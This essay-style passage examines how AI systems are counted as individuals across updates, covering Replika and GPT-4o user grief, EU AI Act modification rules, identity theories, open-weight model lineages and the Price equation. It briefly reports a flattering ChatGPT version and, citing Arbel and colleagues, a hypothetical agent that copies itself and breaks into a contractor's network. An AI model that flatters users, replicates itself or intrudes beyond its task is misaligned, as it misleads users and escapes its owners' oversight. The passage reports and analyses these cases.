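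According to Volný's *Z pohledu firmy se změnil produkt. Z pohledu uživatele možná někdo známý*, a Czech press account, researchers analysed 54,861 posts from Replika and ChatGPT communities and ran seven surveys with 1,452 participants. The share of negative posts rose by about 24.7 percentage points after Replika's update and by 13 points after ChatGPT's. Users in both communities also wrote about loss and asked for the old version more often. Replika users expressed more sadness, while ChatGPT users were more often angry, irritated or surprised.

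*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, adds that in both communities, users who were attached to the chatbot as to a partner showed signs of poor mental health more often than others, and more often wanted its former state back. In one survey, Replika users were asked to imagine losing various things. They expected to be about as disappointed at losing their companion as at losing a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car, but to mourn the companion more than any of these, though less than a beloved pet.

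That survey was about losing a companion outright, so it does not show that people regard an update as a loss. The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a more relevant survey, in which Replika users who thought their chatbot's identity had changed after the 2023 update reported more mourning and worse mental health. But grief may also make a person more likely to say that the companion has become someone else.

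Volný notes that members of these forums and heavy users of companion apps are not typical users, and that the research relied on social media posts and expected grief, without clinical diagnoses or long-term follow-up. It is also hard to separate the effects of removing GPT-4o from those of other events that week. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5 launched with a broken router, which would have annoyed even people who had no feelings about GPT-4o.

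A rise in the share of negative posts can itself be transformational, if the same people became unhappier, or variational, if unhappy people began posting more and contented ones less. The researchers would have to follow individual accounts to tell which happened, and Volný does not say whether they did. The update upset people on either explanation, but 24.7 points is not a measure of how much the average Replika user's mood fell.

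### Three ways to follow a companion

In February 2023, Replika and its companions kept their names, yet users said that someone had gone. In August 2025, the model's name changed but the app and the old chats remained, which is presumably what the student meant by the dead friend's skin. A third case combines the two. In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user claims that GPT-5 answered while the screen still showed "GPT-4o", and calls swapping the "soul" under the same name "a betrayal, not an upgrade". The claim is unverified, though OpenAI did reroute some emotional messages that autumn. In all three cases, users cared most about how the chatbot behaved towards them.

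OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* says that users' earlier conversations "can carry over to newer models", along with what they have said about their interests and goals, though the tone may change. On this account, the service and its record of the customer continue when the model is replaced.

The conversation thread is a third thing to follow through an update. A chat model does not itself remember earlier messages. The software sends it the conversation so far each time it writes a reply. When GPT-5 took over a thread, it received GPT-4o's answers as if they were its own, and it could pick up a pet name or a running joke from them. After the retirement, OpenAI moved these threads to GPT-5.3 Instant or a GPT-5.4 model, so one thread could contain replies from three or more models without a break in the text.

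Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, offers a theory of why a preserved history may not be enough, in which people recognise a particular AI by its appearance and voice, its usual behaviour, and its relationship to them, including shared memories. They give these different weights, and one can partly make up for another. Replika's update left the avatar alone but changed the companion's behaviour and its role as a lover. OpenAI's update kept the shared history but changed the model's manner. Ru's theory concerns future robots that live with people for years, and nobody has yet tested it on them, but it fits both cases reasonably well.

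On Ru's account the judgement also comes in degrees, from a fairly strong sense that the AI is still the same one, through partial continuity, to a clear sense that it is not. Counting individuals requires a yes or a no, which users do not give consistently, as McCarroll's two remarks show. Their grief does not settle the question either, since people grieve for a parent with severe dementia while knowing that this is still their parent. Philosophers distinguish two senses of "the same": being exactly alike, and being one and the same thing. Someone who says "He's not the same person since the accident" denies the first and assumes the second. Much of what Replika's users said could be meant in either sense.

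Some users go further and separate the companion from the product. Lai describes a study by Banks of the closure of Soulmate, another companion app. Some users grieved what they saw as a death, but others tried to "reincarnate" their companion on a different service. For these users, the companion could survive a change of company, weights and name if its personality was preserved.

Whether people see an updated product as the same individual therefore depends on the people, and varies with how attached they are to it. The same update can end a relationship for one customer and fix an annoyance for another, so a rule that followed each user's judgement could give different numbers of individuals for different users.

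### When users can choose the old version

Users' attachments can still affect which version survives, but users can choose the old version over the new one only if both are available. Replika's users did not have that choice between early February and late March 2023, nor did ChatGPT's users for the first day or so after they received GPT-5. They could either leave or stay and complain, options that Lai calls "exit" and "voice", borrowing the economist Albert Hirschman's terms. Users who leave are choosing between products, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, rather than between versions. Users who complain can persuade the company to change its decision, and in both cases they did.

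After GPT-4o returned, paying users could compare it with its replacement for six months, and Altman had said that usage would determine how long it stayed. This comes close to Lewontin's second condition, that variants with different traits survive at different rates. One reason OpenAI gave in January 2026 for retiring GPT-4o was that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

This figure is weak evidence of what users preferred. If it refers to all ChatGPT users, it includes those on free accounts, who could not have chosen GPT-4o. Even 0.1% may be a lot of people, since it would be 700,000 of the roughly 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had in August 2025. Willison noted that many people had stuck with GPT-4o before August because it was the default, and the same habit later favoured GPT-5 and its successors.

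Replika's arrangement allowed a cleaner comparison, because users who had joined before February could choose either version and newcomers could not. Neither Business Insider nor Motherboard reported how many went back to the earlier version.

Removing a version also doesn't necessarily remove its traits. OpenAI says that requests from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have better support for creative work and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. If OpenAI built these models from GPT-4o, the warmth could be inherited. If it instead trained a different line of models to be warm because customers had asked for it, the likeness is more like that of dolphins and sharks, which evolved similar shapes separately because they face similar demands.

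## The EU AI Act: when an updated system counts as a new one

Replika's users could disagree indefinitely about whether an updated companion was still the same one, but officials who approve products have to settle that kind of question. An approval is based on tests of a particular system, so when the maker changes that system, somebody has to decide whether the approval still covers it. Courts face a similar question after an accident, because they have to establish which product caused the harm and who was responsible for it at the time. Some changes have to count as creating a new product, or a company could get approval for one system and sell a different one under its name. But if every bug fix counted, makers would need constant reapproval.

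The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has one set of rules for AI systems and another for the general-purpose models inside them. A system is a finished product, such as a program that ranks job applicants. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many tasks.

### Substantial modifications of high-risk systems

The Act's strictest duties concern high-risk systems, which include software for recruitment, policing and border control, and many medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. *Article 3*, on the European Commission's website, defines when a change to a system already on sale or in use is a "substantial modification". The provider must not have foreseen or planned the change in the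 initial assessment, and the change must either affect compliance with these requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

According to *Recital 128*, on the same site, a system changed in this way counts as "a new AI system" and needs a new assessment. The recital is slightly broader than the definition because it covers changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Under the definition, a new operating system that did not affect compliance would not be a substantial modification. Recitals only explain an EU law, so the definition should prevail.

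The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July and moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. In June 2026, before the EU had formally adopted the amendments, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) put the start at "late 2027 or 2028".

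Schnurr, writing for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, applies the definition to the example of a retailer that buys software for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later also uses it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the software for all its vacancies, retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist in the settings the vendor provides. The vendor might also replace the software's general-purpose model with a newer one that is noticeably more or less accurate. Schnurr leaves these cases open and asks the Commission for guidance.

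Updates like those to ChatGPT could affect a high-risk system by replacing the model it uses. If the vendor had built its software on OpenAI's alias chat-latest, the software would have changed whenever OpenAI updated the alias, without the vendor doing anything. Each time, the vendor would have had to work out whether its assessment allowed for the new model. A vendor that used a snapshot would face the question only when it chose to switch to another or when OpenAI withdrew the one it was using.

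Schnurr's list of changes that might matter covers nearly everything in a configuration, including the weights, system prompts, tools and filters, and even the arrangements for human oversight, which are not software. But a change in any of these makes a new system only if the provider had not planned it and it affects compliance or purpose. This is close to counting by version, with a legal test for which changes are small enough to ignore.

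The answer works less well when several systems depend on each other. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one program to estimate each patient's risk before surgery, and other programs use that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic and to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first program recalibrates it as planned, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The ward program now receives different risk estimates from those its maker tested it with, and may give worse warnings. The ward program hasn't been changed and neither program is legally new, but nobody has assessed the combination now used on patients.

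### Changes planned in advance

Under the definition, a planned change cannot be a substantial modification. Recital 128 applies this to systems that keep learning while in use. Their changes are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them as part of the conformity assessment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA reviews the plan, whereas under the AI Act some providers of high-risk systems may do the conformity assessment themselves, and so judge their own plans.

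Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. Two companies could sell identical software and make the same change to it, and only one would then have a new system, because the other had listed the change in its plan. This would be a strange way to count animals, but it makes sense for approvals, because the regulator wants to know whether anyone has checked the changed system, and someone has already checked the planned change.

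### One model from pre-training onwards

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it will interpret and enforce them. The guidelines are not binding and do not apply to other EU laws, including those on liability.

The Commission says a model's lifecycle begins at "the start of the large pre-training run" (quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). Everything the provider does to the model afterwards belongs to the same lifecycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm summary, says this includes fine-tuning (further training, often for a special purpose) after the model has gone on sale, and that none of this work produces a new model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* connects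 the rule with the duty of providers of the riskiest models to assess risks and maintain security throughout the lifecycle. If each retraining created a new model, a provider could argue that its duties towards the old one had ended.

This is close to counting by lineage. Under the guidelines, GG and HH, the March and April 2025 versions of GPT-4o, were one model if OpenAI made both from the same pre-training run, whether HH descended from GG or separately from a common ancestor. The July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol would also be one model if they came from the same pre-training run, even though OpenAI served both at once.

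Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if its modification takes more than a third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP) used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, another company would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵ to make it a new model, while the original developer could use 3 × 10²⁵ and still have the old one. If the company cannot find out how much compute the original took, it uses a fixed threshold. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this as a third of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with "systemic risk", the most capable class. The new provider's duties normally cover only its own modification, but for a model with systemic risk it takes on all the duties of that class.

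The one-third compute threshold is high. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that few current modifications are likely to reach it, and that institutions have quickly and materially changed what open-weight models can do using far less compute. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, but chose it partly because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

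The table compares how the rules treat some possible changes. In every row except the last, the model is assumed to be part of a high-risk system.

| Change | System | Model |
|---|---|---|
| The provider retrains it within the limits set in its assessment | the same | the same |
| The provider retrains it without having planned to, and errors for one group of people rise above the permitted level | new | the same |
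| The provider rewrites the system prompt so that it can use additional tools | new, if unplanned and compliance is affected | the same |
| Another company fine-tunes it with 1% of the original compute | new, if unplanned and compliance is affected; the company becomes its provider | the same |
| Another company trains it further with half the original compute | new, on the same conditions | new; the company becomes its provider |
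| A company uses prompts to turn a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants | high-risk for the first time; the company becomes its provider | the same |

Under the guidelines, whether a model is new depends on who changed it. If the original developer and a customer each trained a copy further in the same way, using half the original compute, the customer would have a new model and the developer would not, even if the weights were identical. The rule is sensible if its purpose is to decide who must do the paperwork, but it can't be a description of the models themselves, since they don't differ.

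### A triage system after a month of updates

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the Act's rules on modification amount to a theory of when a system persists over time. The paper's main example is software that sorts emergency department patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many more older patients than the software was built for. For about a month, the provider retrains the model overnight on new hospital data. It also adds constraints to reduce unfairness towards particular age groups, and explanations of the form "if this patient were ten years older, they would have received high priority". The hospital's engineers make further changes, which the provider does not oversee.

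Staff then notice that the explanations have become useless because they are the same for different patients. The provider says that the system is the same and that its accuracy has been stable. Many clinicians consider it a different system that needs a full reassessment. The provider has sold licences to twelve institutions.

Under the Act's definition, the provider's claim that the system is "the same" doesn't determine whether it counts as a new one. Because the system's purpose has not changed, the answer depends on what the provider planned and whether the changes affected compliance. An assessment that allowed for regular retraining may cover the overnight updates but might not cover the new explanations. If doctors can no longer learn anything from these explanations, the system may not meet the Act's transparency requirements. The hospital could also be responsible, because anyone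 else who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes the provider of the new one.

Ferrario's answer relies on a theory that he had set out a year earlier. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, identifies an AI system by three things:

1. its function, such as predicting which patients need urgent care;
2. its trustworthiness profile, the list of commitments it must meet to work properly, such as a minimum accuracy or a limit on errors for any group;
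3. its trustworthiness level, a single score for how well it meets them at a given time.

A system at one time is the same as a system at another if all three are equal. The new fairness constraints and explanations changed the triage system's profile, so it ceased to exist unless the provider had determined these changes in advance and the level stayed the same despite a fall in accuracy. The mention of a fall doesn't fit the example, where accuracy was stable, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it because an unplanned change of profile is enough for the system to cease to exist.

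The theory also applies to systems in use at the same time, and Ferrario finds no explicit test for these in the Act. This matters when an authority finds a fault in one copy of a product and has to decide whether other copies must also come off the market. If the twelve institutions have modified their triage software differently, the provider's records for one copy may be of little use in assessing the others.

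### Levels instead of small differences

Ferrario requires trustworthiness levels to be equal rather than similar, because a similarity test would let a chain of small changes link two systems that are nothing alike. He suggests levels that stay constant over a range, so that tiny fluctuations don't end a system's existence. In his simplest example, a system has level 1 if its accuracy is at least 90%, level 0.5 if it is between 70% and 90%, and level 0 below that.

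This solves the problem with chains but makes a system's identity depend on where the boundaries fall. A system whose accuracy falls from 99% to 90% is still the same system, but it becomes a different one if its accuracy then falls to 89%. A further fall to 70% doesn't change its identity again. Whoever designs the scale sets the boundaries, as Ferrario accepts, so two hospitals with different scales could disagree about how many systems they had used over the same year.

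The theory also counts some things as identical that most people would call two. Ferrario describes two parcel-sorting machines in one warehouse that run on different models and may differ in accuracy and safety, but have the same function, profile and overall level. On his criterion, they are identical as sorting robots. Anyone studying selection would need to count them separately, because one can break down while the other keeps working.

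Repaired systems raise a further difficulty. One of Ferrario's examples is a fitness app that gets worse because of a bug and regains its original level when engineers replace its model. Its function, profile and level are then the same as at the start, so by a plain reading of the definition it is the original app again. Ferrario says that the app did not persist, and compares such cases to a watch that someone takes apart and reassembles, which he regards as a different watch. If GPT-4o's profile had included a promise not to flatter users, the version OpenAI restored in April 2025 would have been the old individual under the definition, but a new individual with old weights under the watch comparison.

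### Counting agents for liability

Regulators ask whether an earlier check of a system is still valid, but courts need to know whom to hold responsible. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) consider the courts' problem for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. They imagine a Claude agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up someone's home internet and works with models from other companies. One of them breaks into a defence contractor's network, and it is unclear whether there were eighteen Claude agents or one.

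They distinguish two ways of identifying the culprit. "Thin" identity links an action to a responsible human, such as the agent's owner. They think this will often be inadequate because owners cannot foresee or watch everything a capable agent does. Employers are sometimes liable for what their staff do, but the law also punishes an employee who commits murder. "Thick" identity would similarly allow the agent itself to be penalized. It requires sorting AIs into lasting units with stable, coherent goals.

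The example of twins, Anna and Betty, illustrates the case for counting agents by their goals. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes will not deter Betty. But if the twins are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Betty will gladly let Anna take the blame, and the law has to treat them as a single agent. By this rule, many copies of a model could be one agent if they share goals, and two conversations with the same model could be two agents if their goals differ.

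An update that shortened a model's thinking time would leave the same agent, while one that changed the model's goals would create a new one. Arbel and colleagues cite the flattering version of ChatGPT as an example of a model acquiring aims its makers did not intend, so GG and HH might well count as two agents. But they also think that an agent's goals depend on the system prompt, the user's request and its surroundings, so changing any of these could change the number of agents. Nobody can yet identify an agent's goals reliably enough to keep a register.

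Their evidence that AIs have goals in the relevant sense is that the systems plan, try another way when one fails, and respond to costs. They also built a simulation in which language models change their behaviour when the legal penalties change. This supports the claim that incentives can influence a model during a task, but the count also needs goals that persist across tasks and updates, and retraining may change a model's aims.

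Arbel and colleagues therefore propose to create the units by law. An "A-corp" would be a company owned by humans and run by AIs, with its own property and a digital certificate to authorise its actions. Its AI managers would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since others might waste its money. The company could presumably replace every model it used and remain the same legal person, as ordinary companies do when their staff change.

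### What legal counts can show about selection

The legal test for a new system does not depend on selection among variants. A provider of a high-risk system might build five candidates, test them against one another and install the best, all as planned in its assessment, without creating a new system in law. Another provider might make a single unplanned repair, without considering any alternative, and end up with a new system. The guidelines for general-purpose models reflect selection even less, because a provider's updates never create a new model. OpenAI's choice of HH and its return to GG would both be changes to one model.

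The rules could still influence which versions people get to use. A new conformity assessment takes time and money, so a provider has a reason to prefer a small improvement that doesn't need one to a large improvement that does. It might also divide a large change into steps that each seem harmless. Ferrario warns that vague rules may encourage companies to avoid reassessment in this way, and Schnurr suggests that regulators could check periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. Schnurr also wants routine updates to remain exempt, so that the rules do not discourage improvements. His paper belongs to a series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in that exemption, though he states that the views are his own.

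The Act offers some protection against splitting a change into steps, because the baseline for each update is the initial assessment, not the previous update. Once a provider can't avoid a reassessment, it has a reason to include every other change it has been planning, since one reassessment probably costs less than several. Providers will therefore probably make many small updates and occasional large ones. This is a prediction from their incentives, and there will be no evidence on it until the duties begin.

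For general-purpose models, by contrast, the Act gives the original developer no reason to keep updates small, because even a very large update would not count as a new model. Other companies that modify the model have a reason to use less than a third of the original training compute, but few would reach that threshold anyway, so it probably has little effect.

The rules on testing may matter more. Schnurr notes that an A/B test of an updated system could count either as research or as putting a modified system into use. The Act has a special procedure for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions, which requires a testing plan, registration and participants' informed consent. If comparing versions on users becomes expensive, companies may compare fewer of them, leaving less variation to select from.

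Arbel and colleagues expect selection among A-corps. Those that gave control to the wrong AIs would run out of money for computing power and go out of business, leaving the better-organised ones. The units the law counts would then be the same ones that compete, because the law would have given each its own property to lose. A version of ChatGPT, by contrast, owns nothing, and OpenAI decides how long it runs.

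## Open-weight model families: updates that leave the old version in use

Meta and Alibaba publish the weights of their Llama and Qwen models, so they cannot take a version away from everyone at once, as OpenAI can with ChatGPT, whose weights stay on computers it controls. When Meta or Alibaba improves an open-weight model, it publishes a new file, and anyone who has the old one can keep using it. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still change what it serves under the same name, as the monitoring of API endpoints suggested, but this does not change copies elsewhere.

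Anyone with the file can also make a new version from it. They can fine-tune the model, quantize its weights so that it fits on a smaller computer, or merge its weights with those of other models, for example by averaging them. Many people publish the results on Hugging Face, a website that held about 2.9 million models in July 2026 (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*).

### Rebuilding the family trees

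People who upload a model to Hugging Face can add a tag that names the model they started from and how they changed it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to link children to parents in the records of 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, five were fine-tuned and 13 quantized, and only two, both fine-tuned, had children of their own. A few other family trees on the site were nearly 40 generations deep.

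The tags are voluntary and nobody checks them. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier count in which more than 60% of the site's models had no recorded parent. Some of these were trained from scratch, but others have a parent the uploader didn't name. In July 2025 an anonymous group argued that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. A pattern in the two models' weights correlated at 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the claim.

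Bin Adil and Aamir wrote a program that looks for such similarities in samples of the weights. They tried it on 15 models whose makers had documented where they came from, and it picked the right parent for all 13 models whose parent was among the candidates. The program cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an older one's answers without copying any weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) similarly counts a model as derived only if it takes over another's weights. *LLM DNA* (2025) instead built a family tree from how models behave, without using release dates, and the tree generally matched the known order of descent.

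### Resemblance between relatives

The 1.86 million coexisting models serve different tasks and languages, so they easily meet Lewontin's first condition, that individuals differ. Heredity needs more evidence. Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata as its DNA. This metadata is a short text of tags, stored by Hugging Face, that lists traits such as the model's licence, supported languages and task. The team turned each text into a list of numbers, one per term, with common terms counting for less. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 if the texts use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share none.

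Models in the same family were much more alike than models picked at random. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent. If the changes were random, siblings would be less alike than parent and child, because they would differ by two sets of changes instead of one. Laufer and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned models tend to change in the same direction.

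Part of the similarity between siblings may come from a tag in their records that names their parent. The parent lacks this tag, so siblings would look more like each other than like the parent unless the researchers removed it. The average also mostly describes the largest families, because a parent with 500 children supplies 124,750 pairs of siblings and a parent with five supplies ten.

The weights support the opposite conclusion. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 176 language models from 16 families. If each model's weights are treated as a point, fine-tuning is a step away from the parent's point. The paper found that steps from one parent to different children usually go in nearly unrelated directions. If two steps are equally long and at right angles, the siblings are √2 (about 1.4) times as far from each other as from their parent.

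The same geometry shows which of two related models came first. In this example, the two children lie 90° apart as seen from the parent, but the parent and one child lie only 45° apart as seen from the other child. With another related model for comparison, this method identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of cases, though the researchers took the correct answers from Hugging Face's own records.

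Models derived from the same parent can have similar tags but different weights. Weights are better evidence of descent than tags, because they determine how a model behaves, while a tag is only what the uploader wrote. Bin Adil and Aamir found that weights sampled from a quantized copy of Mistral 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original's and 0.003 with those of an unrelated model of the same shape.

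### Traits that change in one direction

The licence changed in about 15% of 320,065 links between a parent model and a model derived from it, mostly from restrictive licences, such as those Google and Meta write for their own models, to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the agreement, yet developers most often replaced it with Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such condition. Relabelling the model presumably doesn't cancel Google's terms.

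Derived models also supported fewer languages than their parent models and were more likely to support only English. The task changed in 23% of cases, usually from a general one to a more specialised one. Derived models' model cards, the pages that document them, were on average about half as long as their parents', and about 30% were marked as generated by software.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that models are adapting to pressures in their environment, such as demand for products in English. This may explain why developers make the changes, but it does not show selection among models. The researchers compared each child with its own parent, and such a drift could appear even if every model had equally many children. This is closer to Lamarck's account of giraffes, in which all their necks lengthen a little in each generation, than to Darwin's.

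By contrast, more popular models seem to have longer documentation. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the most downloaded tenth of models on Hugging Face had model cards with a median of 451 words, compared with 234 for the bottom 80%. If models with longer cards also left more descendants, selection would favour long cards while each new generation shortened them. But Wu and colleagues measured an association, and a well-known company may write longer documentation and attract more users for unrelated reasons.

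### Unequal numbers of descendants

Some families have far more derived models than others. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and the models that others derived from them. Qwen's share of new derived models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

It is harder to show that Qwen's traits caused this. Small size is a plausible cause, since models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and Alibaba offers many small models. But the Qwen3 family alone has 66 models, so Qwen may also have more descendants because it offers more models to build on.

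Chance and timing matter too. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) uses Laufer and colleagues' data to study models that handle both images and text. Of the 22,928 models fine-tuned from text-only parents, 50 (0.218%) could handle both, compared with 1,005 of the 1,526 (65.9%) fine-tuned from parents that already could. Three parents accounted for 48.9% of the fine-tuning within the image-and-text group. In biology, a founder effect occurs when a few early arrivals pass their traits to a whole population, whether or not those traits were useful.

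Cebrian also found that about 60% of image-and-text models had no recorded parent, and took this as a sign that the ability usually enters through models that start new lineages. This is weak evidence on its own, because more than 60% of all models on the site have no recorded parent. Cebrian notes that many image-and-text models contain an existing language model.

Whether a family looks successful also depends on what one counts:

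| Measure | What it counts | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Requests for a model's files | Automated tests inflate it; a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of people counts once |
| Likes | Users who marked the model as liked | Few models get any |
| Derived models | Models whose tag names this one as the parent | Uploaders may leave the tag out; spam and repackaged copies inflate it |
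| Use through OpenRouter | Amount of text that hosted copies process | It covers one marketplace, and only the ten most used open models each month |

In January 2026, developers were still making about a tenth of new derived models from Llama, but Meta had no model in OpenRouter's top ten. Lambert and Brand say that the available usage data follow the same trends as downloads. That may be true of whole families, but the agreement is looser for individual models. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.36 between downloads and likes. In *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024), the number of Hugging Face applications using a model correlated at 0.29 with its downloads and 0.66 with its likes. Wu and colleagues also found that quantized models made up 31.1% of the less-liked group and 14.7% of the most-liked, but the difference almost disappeared when they ranked models by downloads.

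The right measure depends on what counts as an individual. If each copy of the weights is an individual, every download is a birth. If each distinct set of weights is an individual, only a derived model is a birth, and one still has to decide whether to count quantized copies. Laufer and colleagues include them in Granite's family, while Lambert and Brand leave out copies that people have merely repackaged to run on their own computers. If all 13 of Granite's quantized children are such copies, Granite has five children instead of 18.

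### Whether success is inherited

Lewontin's third condition requires that models with many descendants have children that also have many. Resemblance between parent and child in tags or weights does not establish this. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) works out what selection among models would favour, but assumes heredity, variation and selection.

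As a rough indication, Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 fine-tuned models with a recorded parent, of which 40,922 also had a recorded grandparent. So about 79% descended directly from the model at the root of their tree, and a fine-tuned model had on average only 0.21 fine-tuned children. At that rate, a line would soon die out unless new root models kept appearing. Similarly, the queen in a beehive lays nearly all the eggs, and most of her daughters lay none.

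The average probably understates how many children fine-tuned models eventually have, because many were new when the researchers collected the data. Missing tags also hide some parent-child links. A better test would compare models of the same age to see whether those whose parents have many children also have more children themselves.

### Ancestors that stay in use

When Meta releases a new Llama, the old version stays available, unlike when OpenAI updates GPT-4o. Thousands of developers can then each choose which version to use. Although Meta and Google released few open models in the year before Lambert and Brand's report, about 10% of new derived models were still based on Llama and about 10% on Gemma.

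A whole family is hard to count as one changing individual. A child exists alongside its parent and has different traits, so the argument from coexistence, which applied to the two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, applies to almost every fine-tuned model. Branching is another problem. If every child were the same individual as its parent, two siblings would also be the same individual, even if one wrote code, the other translated Romanian, and they had different owners.

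An old version can also be merged with a newer one to produce another model. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, bred a population of models over six generations by merging them. In every run, merging a model with its own ancestor gave better results than merging it with a contemporary. Gilestro compares the stored ancestors to a seed bank.

### Models with several parents

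A fine-tuned model has one parent, as in asexual reproduction, but a merged model has at least two. *Model Merging* (2026) describes merging a version of Mistral 7B trained for mathematics in English with versions trained for other languages. The merged models' accuracy on school maths problems in Romanian, Dutch, German and Japanese was 10–20% higher than that of both parents. Most merges in practice combine models that, like these, descend from one base model.

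A merged model's weights are approximately a weighted average of its parents' weights:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, with α₁ + α₂ + … = 1

Here y is the merged model's weights, each x is one parent model's weights, and each α is that parent's share. Bin Adil and Aamir estimated the shares from y and the x's. For one merge whose maker had published the recipe, their estimates were within 0.011 of the true values.

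A merged model cannot always be assigned to the lineage of the parent with the largest share, because two parents may contribute equally, and some recipes vary the shares by layer, so that one parent dominates the early layers and another the late ones. The merged model also cannot be the same individual as both parents, since the parents would then be the same individual as each other. Similarly, bread wheat descends from three wild grasses but is not a later stage of any of them.

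Most studies of model families avoid the problem. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) allows each model exactly one parent and assumes that no generation is missing. Laufer and colleagues used only the first-listed parent when they measured tree depth. They left merged models out when they compared relatives, partly on the grounds that merging is much rarer than other ways of deriving a model. Among children of text-only models, though, Cebrian counted 11,594 merging links, about half the number of fine-tuning links. The number of merged models is smaller than the number of merging links because each merged model adds one link for each recorded parent.

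Not every pair of models can merge. In Gilestro's experiments, lineages lost the ability to merge when they had learned conflicting conventions, but not when they had merely drifted apart. Biologists often use a similar test, whether two groups can still interbreed, to tell species apart. Merging also joins families that were separate. Laufer and colleagues expect that, if merging becomes more popular, nearly all the models on Hugging Face could end up in one connected network. If each connected family counted as one individual, that network would then have hardly any others to compete with.

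## How much selection each way of counting finds

The way we count affects how much selection we find among chat assistants as well as open models, and we can calculate the size of the effect.

The calculation has to use invented numbers, because companies rarely publish how often each version of an assistant flatters its users. OpenAI gave no such rates in its long explanation of the GPT-4o rollback. According to the AI news site Mixed, as cited in Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI's October 2026 note about a less flattering GPT-6 Luna also had no example conversations or comparative results.

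Suppose three assistants, A, B and C, each have a third of all users, and every user asks the same number of questions. A flatters in 10% of its answers, B in 20% and C in 30%, so the average is 20%. A's company then updates A in place, and A starts to flatter in 40% of its answers. Nobody switches assistants, so the average rises to (40 + 20 + 30) / 3 = 30%. The question is how much of this 10-point rise is selection.

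Biologists divide such changes with the Price equation, the general formula for separating selection from everything else:

change in average = Σ (change in share × old rate) + Σ (new share × change in rate)

The first sum is called selection and the second transmission. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, describes selection as the part of the change due to changes in the frequencies of things. But anyone using the equation first has to decide what the things are, and for AI products there are several options.

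### Products and versions

If we count by product, A, B and C each have a third of users before and after the update, so selection is zero. The whole rise is transmission, because A's rate went up by 30 points and A has a third of the users.

If we count by version and ignore descent, old A, new A, B and C are four separate versions. Old A's share falls from a third to zero, new A's rises from zero to a third, and the shares of B and C don't change. Selection is then −⅓ × 10 + ⅓ × 40 = 10, so all 10 points look like selection.

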